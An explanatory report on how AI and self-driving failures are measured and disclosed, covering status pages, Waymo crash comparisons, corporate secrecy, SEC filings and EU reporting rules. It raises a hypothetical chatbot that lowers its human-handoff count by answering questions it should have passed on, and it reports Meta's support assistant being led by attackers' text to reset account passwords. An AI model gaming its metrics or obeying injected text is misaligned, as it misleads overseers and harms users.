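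On July 8, 2025, OpenAI announced on the same page that it was investigating a problem and then that all affected services had recovered, without giving a cause. Wu found that 95% of companies' status reports omit the root cause. Among the disruptions with a known cause, 27% began with a cloud supplier, 20% with a new release or a changed setting, and 19% with too much demand. The unexplained disruptions could have a quite different mix of causes.

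Wu traced 95% of the incidents at model developers to official status pages or archived copies of them, which confirms that the companies announced those incidents. This check can't detect outages the companies didn't announce. Some of the other sources are websites that copy status pages, so two matching reports may both come from the company.

Customers' behavior provides more independent evidence. Wu examined Ethereum, a public blockchain on which anyone can see when traders release new automated trading programs. During OpenAI outages, traders released about a third fewer of these programs than at comparable times (95% confidence interval 6% to 52%), while arbitrage programs already running traded as usual. This suggests that the announced outages interrupted programmers' work.

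Some failures don't look like outages. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) stress-tested software that routes requests to several companies' models. They found one fault that lost conversation history and another that corrupted the instructions an agent sends to its tools. The servers returned the normal success code, so a monitor that checks only whether a service responds would have recorded perfect uptime. Their catalogue has only five entries, so it can't show how common these faults are.

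### Where providers and users disagree

Users report problems to sites such as Downdetector, which infers an outage when complaints jump. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis by Ookla, a network-testing company, of 3.7 million US reports about AI services. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Across four major AI apps, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

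This looks like a steep decline in reliability, especially at Anthropic, but growth may explain part of it. If the median covers the whole period, a service that gained many users would cross the threshold more easily in later months, because each outage would produce more complaints. Wu's registry, by contrast, shows similar hours of disruption at Anthropic and OpenAI. The two sources cover different periods, and Wu's figures are for developers' tools, so neither refutes the other.

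Research on ordinary cloud services has compared users' and providers' reports more directly. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) checked whether failures listed on official status pages coincided with bursts of user complaints. Four of five major failures at the code-hosting site GitHub did, as did two of four at Amazon's cloud service. Many minor failures had no matching complaints. Providers rated most of their failures as minor, but the volume of complaints suggested that most were moderately severe.

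The number of complaints depends on how many people are using a service. GitHub began investigating a major failure at 4:06 a.m. UTC on July 13, 2020, early morning in Europe and late evening in the US. No users complained at first, and reports rose only as people started work. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (Cetin, 2023) found almost no complaints about Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services at weekends. The services may have failed less often then, or fewer customers may have been working.

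User reports can also reveal problems that a status page omits. Users complained unusually often about Amazon's cloud service in October 2019, and the press reported that attackers had flooded it with traffic. Cetin found no outage notice for this on Amazon's status page.

Talluri and colleagues found that failures reported by users were shorter than those reported by providers, while Cetin found that they were longer. Both used Downdetector reports from 2018 to 2020 about the same three cloud companies, although Talluri and colleagues also used other sources. Much of the difference probably comes from how they turned complaints into failures. Cetin examined pages that each covered nearly 24 hours and counted the quarter of that time with the most complaints as failure time. This method assigns up to six hours of failure to each page, however long the service was really down.

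### What these sources can support

Incident databases are most useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. One entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) describes a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, a failure that developers of similar chatbots can now test for.

The databases are less informative about causes, because news articles seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues point to an exception, the first case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published their findings, and a researcher used them to identify 24 sources of risk. The AIID has tried to fill this gap by asking companies to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents have received a public response since that effort began.

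Public incident databases are better evidence about public harms. Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to study who was harmed, who built and ran the system, and whether anyone was held accountable. They found that many incidents involving large technology companies drew few formal responses or none, even though it was clear who was responsible. Once duplicates and false reports are removed, the number of recorded harms is also a minimum for the true number.

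A minimum count of incidents can't provide a failure rate, because the databases don't record how much people used the systems. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate both harm and use for their study of chatbots and self-harm. When they allowed for errors in those estimates, they found only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, a 10% probability that both had risen, and a 32% probability that the trends were too small to classify. They could not classify the trends for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

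## What crash reports and mileage show about automated driving

For some self-driving cars, the public has the usage figures that incident databases lack. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage. Anyone can calculate Waymo's crash rate per mile and compare it with that of human drivers, though the result depends heavily on which crashes they count.

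### California's disengagement reports

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, an exit from self-driving mode counted as a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take over. Companies with testing permits had to report disengagements and test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The reports that California DMV (2026) released in February cover more than 9 million miles.

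Disengagement rates are hard to interpret. If two companies test identical cars and one tells its drivers to take over whenever a cyclist comes near, that company will report more disengagements, even though its tests are probably safer. The low rate that Pan and colleagues found for Waymo may therefore reflect its drivers' instructions and its choice of routes as well as its software. The reports also left out driving in commercial service.

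On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that end these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they offered no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Stakeholders had asked for a narrower measure, partly because they considered the old one burdensome. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies will instead report:

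- each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure
- each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until a person drives or retrieves it
- hard braking during tests on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more
- total miles, in both testing and commercial service

Reports of stuck cars cover stops that crash reports would leave out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The DMV had previously learned of stuck cars only from social media and the news. The new rules, which the DMV is phasing in, also extend crash reporting to commercial service. Crash reporting would continue in California even if the federal government ended its own programme.

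### The federal crash file

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes in which automated driving was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order was meant to help NHTSA find safety defects, so companies must describe each crash but need not report how far their cars drove. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation that tabulated the reports for NHTSA, states that it makes no safety claims.

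The file also needs a lot of cleaning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. It started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same crash as another record, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers discarded about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or the event wasn't what they considered a crash. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. They ended up with 736 crashes.

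At first, companies had to report any physical contact. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 set a property damage threshold for reporting, close to the one at which human drivers have to tell the police. Companies now report certain crashes within five days and others monthly. In 2026, NHTSA moved to renew the programme. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amendment for exempting some crashes and doing little about companies that underreport.

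The new threshold makes the file's newer reports easier to compare with police data but harder to compare with its older ones. If a company reported fewer crashes per mile after June 2025, the rule change alone might explain the drop.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo has published several comparisons of its cars with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes in that study was 55% lower than the human baseline, and its rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

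A 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists reductions of 85% for suspected serious injuries, 96% for crashes at intersections and 92% for crashes with pedestrians.

The newest comparison, on Waymo's safety page, covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas.

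| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the baseline rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% through chance alone. Deaths alone would be even harder to compare, since human drivers would average only about three over this distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

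Waymo builds the comparison in four steps.

1. It takes its own crashes from the federal file, regardless of fault. It leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was parked in a valid space.
2. For the human baseline, it divides police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles by the miles they drove in the same areas, excluding freeways.
3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police.
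4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

Without the third step, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate its advantage if human drivers fail to report some of these crashes.

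The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the baseline predicts 404, a reduction of 96%. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where a driverless car can avoid hitting the car ahead more easily than it can stop the car behind from hitting it. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where the baseline predicts 169, a reduction of 48%.

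### An outside check on the crash rate

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS matched the two kinds of data differently. They read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes, and 64 of those 159 involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

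This result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Their sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, and counting them all would have made Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if about 139 of the 308 excluded crashes belonged in the comparison. The federal file mentions police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers excluded across all companies. If Waymo's share was the same and all of those crashes belonged in the comparison, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

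Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%. This weighting corrects for Waymo having driven mostly in Phoenix, where human drivers had the highest crash rate.

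IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's latest figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring because the two baselines are very different. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use most.

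The IIHS study isn't fully independent of Waymo. It used the company's mileage, and the company wrote the crash descriptions that the researchers read. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for this kind of study. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require companies to report miles by month, location and mode of operation.

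### Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles

Insurance claims offer another measure of failure. Someone whose car is damaged by a robotaxi has a reason to file a claim, whatever the company reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a 2024 study in which Waymo's cars had nine third-party claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Those rates were 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% and 90% lower than for newer cars with modern driver-assistance features.

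The study used Waymo's own claims record and is a joint technical report of Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. Four of its six authors had also worked on Waymo's 7.1-million-mile paper. The study therefore measures failure differently but is not an independent assessment. Its counts are also small. It found two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected at the human rate, which is compatible with a true reduction of about 71% to 99%.

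Claims data also include fewer events than crash reports, because insurers consider who was at fault. Waymo had about 0.43 liability claims per million miles in this study. Its crash rate in the federal file is more than ten times as high, but calculating that rate requires estimating the mileage.

### How outsiders proceed without operator data

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* shows how to make such an estimate from company announcements. Waymo said that it had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. From these milestones, the paper estimated that Waymo drove 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. The federal file contains 648 Waymo crashes for that period and those areas, which gives

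648 crashes / 116 million miles = 5.6 crashes per million miles

If the true mileage was between 100 million and 130 million, the rate was between 5.0 and 6.5. The paper gives a range of 4.8 to 6.3, which would correspond to about 103 million to 135 million miles.

Waymo's other figures suggest the true rate was near the bottom of the range. Its driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024, 170.7 million by the end of 2025, and 262.7 million in the same four areas by June 2026. If they drove at a steady pace between these dates, they covered about 130 million miles during the study period, and the rate was about 5 per million miles. The paper's mileage covers only driverless cars, but the paper doesn't describe removing crashes in which a test driver was present. If it included such crashes, the driverless rate was even lower.

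The estimates for single cities are less reliable. The paper assigned Austin 7.3 million miles and calculated 10.2 crashes per million, the highest rate of the four. But Austin's total grew by about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, so its true rate was probably much lower. The paper divided the miles according to each city's past share, which undercounted Austin's miles because Austin was growing faster than the others.

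Researchers outside Waymo can now avoid most of this guesswork for the company's cars. The release notes from Waymo (2025) list downloadable files with the miles driven in each city and the federal ID of each crash, so researchers can calculate the miles driven between releases by subtracting the earlier mileage from the later. No other major robotaxi operator voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

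Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares how common each type of crash is, which doesn't require mileage. It includes every company in the federal file and compares 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model classified each crash from the company's description. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car struck the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

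These results don't measure how often the cars crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them while turning across traffic, and a robotaxi fleet has 200 crashes over the same distance, also with 20 while turning across traffic. Turning crashes make up 20% of the human drivers' total and 10% of the robotaxis' total, but the robotaxis have them just as often and crash twice as often overall.

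Jang also found problems that affect other studies of the file. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" returns almost only Waymo's crashes. Tows are a poor sign of severity because companies may tow a lightly damaged car that can no longer drive itself. The companies' wording also affects how crashes are classified. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions.

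### An evaluation contract for crash data

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) argues that people often misread data collected for regulators as if it were designed to compare systems. The paper identifies four mismatches between such data and the claims people base on it.

- **Construct:** the recorded event isn't the ability that people want to judge. A disengagement may show a cautious test driver instead of an unsafe car.
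- **Exposure:** the count has no suitable denominator, as in the federal crash file.
- **Domain:** the system worked under different conditions from those in the claim. Crash rates on city streets don't establish safety on freeways.
- **Capture and governance:** companies differ in what they detect and report, and the one with the best data may have an interest in the result.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what would make a comparison valid. An evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data exist. They also want developers to plan this before deployment, because nobody can recover exposure data that a company never logged.

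Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the cities where it operates.

| Requirement | What Waymo provides | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability and a matching outcome | Crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault | Empty cars reduce injuries without better driving |
| Specify the exposure | 271.3 million driverless miles, by city | The miles are Waymo's own figures |
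| Define the conditions | Surface streets in five metropolitan areas, with an adjustment for location | Results may differ in new cities and on freeways |
| Document how events enter the data | Federal crash IDs and a published method | The allowance for unreported human crashes is a national estimate |
| Explain access, comparison and independence | Public files and a named human baseline | Waymo chose the outcomes and did the analysis |

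Empty cars could account for some of the 82%. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were at risk. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes. They can't explain the whole advantage, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, and a pedestrian is no safer when the car is empty. The similar reduction in airbag deployments also suggests that Waymo's cars avoid serious impacts.

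Waymo's claim therefore holds up well for injury crashes per mile in these cities. It doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person, because the human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also leaves out failures that injure nobody, such as blocking an ambulance.

The contract helps an evaluator find these limits, but it doesn't set a standard for passing. Two evaluators could fill in the same table and disagree about whether Waymo's role in the analysis makes the result too uncertain to use. Lin and colleagues describe their proposal as conceptual and haven't tested whether it leads people to better conclusions.

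### What carries over to language models

Lin and colleagues suggest that the same questions apply to medical AI and autonomous agents, but say more study is needed on how well the contract transfers. The trouble with disengagements seems likely to recur there. For example, if a company counts how often its chatbot hands a customer to a human and treats a lower number as better, the chatbot could improve its score by answering questions it should have handed over.

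Exposure is harder to define for a chatbot than for a car because a chatbot has no natural unit like the mile. Suppose chatbot A answers a billing question in one long reply, while chatbot B takes five short ones. If each gives one wrong answer in 2% of conversations, A fails in 2% of its replies and B in 0.4%. B looks five times as reliable per reply, even though its customers get a wrong answer just as often.

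Counting tasks of one kind, such as refund requests, avoids this problem, but it doesn't produce a single rate for a chatbot that also writes essays and debugs code, because there is no obvious way to add those tasks together. Even miles differ in difficulty. Waymo's human baseline has 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the comparison has to account for where the cars drive. A fair comparison of chatbots would need a similar adjustment for what users ask.

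Chatbots also lack a ready-made human baseline. Police record many human crashes, but no public agency records how often billing clerks quote the wrong amount. A company could create its own baseline by randomly assigning half of its refund requests to staff and half to the chatbot, then having graders judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. Staff and the chatbot would then handle the same mix of requests and be judged by the same definition of failure. Crash researchers have had to approximate these conditions by adjusting their data.

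## Why companies withhold failure data

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies may keep failure records private for good reasons, such as protecting their users, or because they don't want anyone to see how often their products fail. Researchers have asked employees about these reasons, and Tesla has had to defend one of them in court.

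### What employees of self-driving companies said

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people, each from a different organisation, who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. Six worked in the traditional car industry, five worked at firms that specialise in self-driving technology, and one was a university professor. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks because companies' wish to protect intellectual property had made open recruitment difficult. They interviewed each person for 50 to 90 minutes during 2023 and sorted the answers into themes.

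All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing data. One described test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. Yet none reported using outside crash data to design cars, and most didn't want to release their own.

The interviewees' main worry was that crash records reveal how a company designs its cars. For example, one interviewee's team searches its recordings for a person lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist hit by a car usually ends up there. A rival that received the team's files could copy this idea. Recordings can also reveal unreleased sensors and show where the current software fails.

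Companies also withheld failure data because it was expensive to label. Raw recordings don't mark the dangerous moments, so staff have to decide what counts as dangerous, then find and label it. One interviewee's company had stopped outsourcing this work and built an in-house team of 600 to 700 people. Another interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market.

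Sandhaus and colleagues also describe data sharing as political even within a company, but the quotations they publish are mostly about rivalry between companies. One interviewee said that every company thinks it has a unique advantage. If many of them collect the same data on the same streets, some are probably withholding records similar to those their rivals already have.

Twelve interviews can show which reasons exist, but not how common each one is. Even if the twelve had been a random sample and had all agreed on something, as many as 22% of such employees could still disagree. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers suspect that people who agreed to talk are more open than their colleagues. The study also covers only Western companies. No interviewee had the job title of lawyer or senior executive, though such people often decide what a company releases. The interviews are therefore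 better evidence of what crash data reveal about a car's design than of how much legal concerns affect the final decision to release the data.

### Which reasons would also cover a failure rate

A company can publish a failure rate without releasing the records behind it. A chatbot developer, for example, could state how many conversations it graded, how many failed, and how often the grader was wrong. Some reasons for secrecy apply only to the records, while others would also apply to the rate.

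Privacy is a good reason to withhold many raw records. The interviewees thought carmakers could solve this problem, since most already blur faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse. The problem is harder to solve with chat logs, because people can identify themselves in anything they type. Removing personal details can also distort the evidence, as OpenAI warned about its count of fabricated facts. But a failure rate for a million conversations identifies nobody, so privacy would justify withholding a rate only for very small groups, such as the three employees of one clinic.

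Security is also a reason to withhold mainly the individual records. Suppose a billing chatbot reveals other customers' accounts to anyone who types a certain phrase. Publishing the conversation would show attackers what to type, so the company has good reason to wait until it has fixed the fault. It could still publish the number of such leaks per million conversations without revealing the phrase.

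Contracts can forbid a company from sharing its customers' data, and Sandhaus and colleagues found that carmakers sometimes advise their partners to withhold data. Companies with these obligations can often still publish a failure rate. Microsoft researchers couldn't share customers' raw data because of confidentiality agreements, but they published how often one unnamed customer's requests timed out. A company can also publish a single figure that combines data from many customers. In the earlier Microsoft study, however, company policy kept even the total number of incidents secret.

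The competition argument would also cover failure rates. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for more details of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla objected that competitors could analyse how well each version works and might work out how many crashes involved each system. The Drive quotes Tesla's concern that rivals could "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software. But buyers and regulators need the same information to judge whether a system is reliable.

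In April 2026 a federal judge partly agreed with Tesla, accepting that releasing software and hardware versions and crash narratives would cause competitive harm. But the judge found that NHTSA hadn't shown such harm for data on the conditions in which Tesla's systems are designed to operate, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Seven months earlier, another judge had also let NHTSA withhold commercial information obtained from Tesla, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025).

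The April ruling concerned details of individual crashes, but it also limits which crash rates outsiders can calculate. Without the software version, they can't calculate a rate for each version, even if they know the mileage. The insurance institute's researchers who checked Waymo's record needed the crash narratives to decide which crashes to compare with police data. Redactions can also hide causes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep marked business information about eight other reports confidential.

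Waymo reveals its crash rate and still competes, which weakens the claim that a company can't do both. However, Waymo's figures are favourable, and a company with a worse record would have more to lose by revealing its own.

Legal liability also gives companies a motive to hide failure rates. If a company's own records show a high rate, they could help an injured person prove that the company knew about a problem. In 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay over $200 million. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), a strongly critical article, accuses the company of trying to hide crash data from a court. Crash records can also expose drivers who broke the law. One interviewee told Sandhaus and colleagues that many rare events involve such drivers, and the researchers note that drivers might therefore refuse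 to let companies collect data.

Liability helps explain why companies keep failure records secret, but it is a weaker justification for doing so, because people harmed by a product may need the records to prove their case. The argument for protecting individual reports is stronger, since staff may record fewer failures if every note could end up in court. Aviation addresses this problem with reporting systems that avoid punishing the people who report. The risk of underreporting is a reason to protect a pilot's or an engineer's account of a mistake, but a weak reason to withhold the total number of mistakes.

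Companies may also fear, with good reason, that if they detect and report more failures, they will look worse than competitors that don't. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites a hospital study which found that harmful events may be ten times as common as earlier measurements suggested. A hospital that adopted the study's more thorough method could appear ten times as dangerous as before, even if its care hadn't changed.

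This reason applies to failure rates as well as records, but a company could publish the share of failures it catches along with its rate, so that readers could correct for differences in detection. The first company to publish would still attract criticism that silent competitors avoid. Fear of that criticism is therefore a stronger argument against one company publishing alone than against a law that makes every company publish.

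### What companies tell investors

Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though these mentions were often generic.

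*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI goes on to cause. The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as security weaknesses and discrimination. Its labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of both (kappas of 0.92 and 0.89). For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from both before and after the event.

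In 950 of these cases (50%), the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk before the incident and didn't do so in its next regular filing. In 845 (44%), it disclosed the risk both before and after. It added the risk only afterwards in 99 cases and dropped it in seven.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, false information and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money, and that harms that are spread across the public rarely give any one person grounds to sue.

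The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't show that companies have become more open about their own failures. Most companies began to mention AI risks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and a company that lists more risks will match more incidents whether or not it has learned from them. Only 6% of new warnings came within a year of a similar incident at the same company.

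The researchers also randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. After shuffling, warnings published before the incident matched 54% of system failures, compared with 62% in the real data, so much of the match could come from companies listing many risks. For harms to society, warnings matched 29% of incidents after shuffling but only 1% in the real data, so chance couldn't explain the near-absence of warnings about these harms.

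### Disclosing a risk and disclosing an event

A company can warn investors that its AI might fail without telling them that it has. In January 2023, Microsoft warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed." Allmendinger and colleagues count this as disclosing the risk behind a later incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up during long conversations. The warning was accurate, but investors couldn't learn from it how often the chatbot made things up.

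Chincholikar and Chawla instead searched company reports for specific incidents. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they checked the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

Only four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. One was the failure of Zillow's algorithm-assisted business of buying and selling homes, which cost it about $304 million. Two were incidents at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, one of them linked to a $478 million restructuring cost. The fourth was a lawsuit against Meta. In three more cases, the company disclosed a legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. After rechecking, the researchers decided that one of these three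 disclosures, also involving General Motors, did identify the incident.

For 278 of the other incidents, the company had discussed a similar technology or harm in general terms. For 22, the researchers found nothing related. They then read every relevant filing for 40 of these 300 and found no missed disclosures.

The two studies seem to disagree because they measure different things.

| | Allmendinger and colleagues | Chincholikar and Chawla |
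|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,901 | 307 |
| Main question | Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Did the company identify this event? |
| Filings compared | Before and after the incident | The 12 months after the incident |
| Share disclosed | 50% | 1.3% |

The two studies nearly agree on how often the company reported the event itself. Allmendinger and colleagues found such reports for 33 of their 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The agreement is reassuring, but the findings are not fully independent because both studies used the AI Incident Database.

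The figures for risk warnings depend much more on how closely a warning has to match the incident. In Chincholikar and Chawla's sample, the filings had at least some related language for 93% of incidents. The share fell to 30% when the language had to either match both the technology and the harm, or identify the event or its legal consequences.

Meta's filings show how a general warning can leave out a specific failure. In January 2026, Meta warned investors that its AI tools exposed it to new vulnerabilities, including prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model ignore its instructions. In April, hackers took over Instagram accounts by getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset passwords. Meta revised the warning in its next filing, but Allmendinger and colleagues judged that the new text added nothing about this type of risk.

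Securities law may discourage frank warnings, because a company that says nothing about a risk may be safer from private lawsuits than one that mentions it carelessly. Private investors can't sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened can be misleading, and the SEC has settled such charges with Facebook and two other companies.

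### Whether most incidents are too small to report

The results of both studies could have an innocent explanation, since most incidents may be too small to matter to investors. One misleading image in Google's search results is unlikely to affect Alphabet's revenue noticeably. Size could explain why Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Chincholikar and Chawla point out that securities filings were never meant to be a register of incidents, and that some companies in their sample had only hosted someone else's content. Neither study shows that a company broke the law.

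This explanation fits the few events that companies did identify, which mostly involved large costs or legal proceedings. But it can fully explain why companies didn't disclose the other incidents only if those incidents cost little, and neither study measured their cost. Companies disclosed the event or its legal consequences for two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

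Even if every omission was justified, disclosures based on investors' needs are a poor guide to reliability. A chatbot could give wrong answers in one conversation in 200 without noticeably affecting a very large company's revenue, while a small company might have to disclose the same failure rate because it threatened the whole business. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the SEC should specify which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major outages. Companies could then report more large failures, but scattered errors would probably remain below the threshold.

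The filings also don't cover some of the most widely used AI systems. Allmendinger and colleagues could study only companies that file with the SEC, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

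## How outsiders can obtain or check failure data

Companies' filings to investors rarely identify AI failures, but outsiders have other ways to learn about them. Governments can require companies to report failures, and some companies disclose them voluntarily. A reviewer can work inside a company, or several companies can give their records to a neutral body. A company can also let outsiders check its figures without showing them users' conversations.

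| Route | Who sees the data | Does it include exposure? | Who checks completeness | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal incident reports | A regulator | No | The regulator, if it investigates | Summaries or nothing |
| Voluntary disclosure | Everyone, once the company decides | Rarely | Nobody | The company's account of single incidents |
| Review inside a company | A few people bound by confidentiality | Sometimes | The reviewers, within the access they get | Conclusions, after redactions |
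| Pooled schemes | A neutral holder | Yes for flight data, no for pilots' reports | The holder, in part | General lessons and some combined figures |
| Technical checks | The company sees the logs, outsiders see results | Yes | Outsiders, in part | Rates |

### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). One applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the other to the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

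According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the authorities in the country where it happened within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. But a 2026 amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so outsiders can't expect much from this duty before then.

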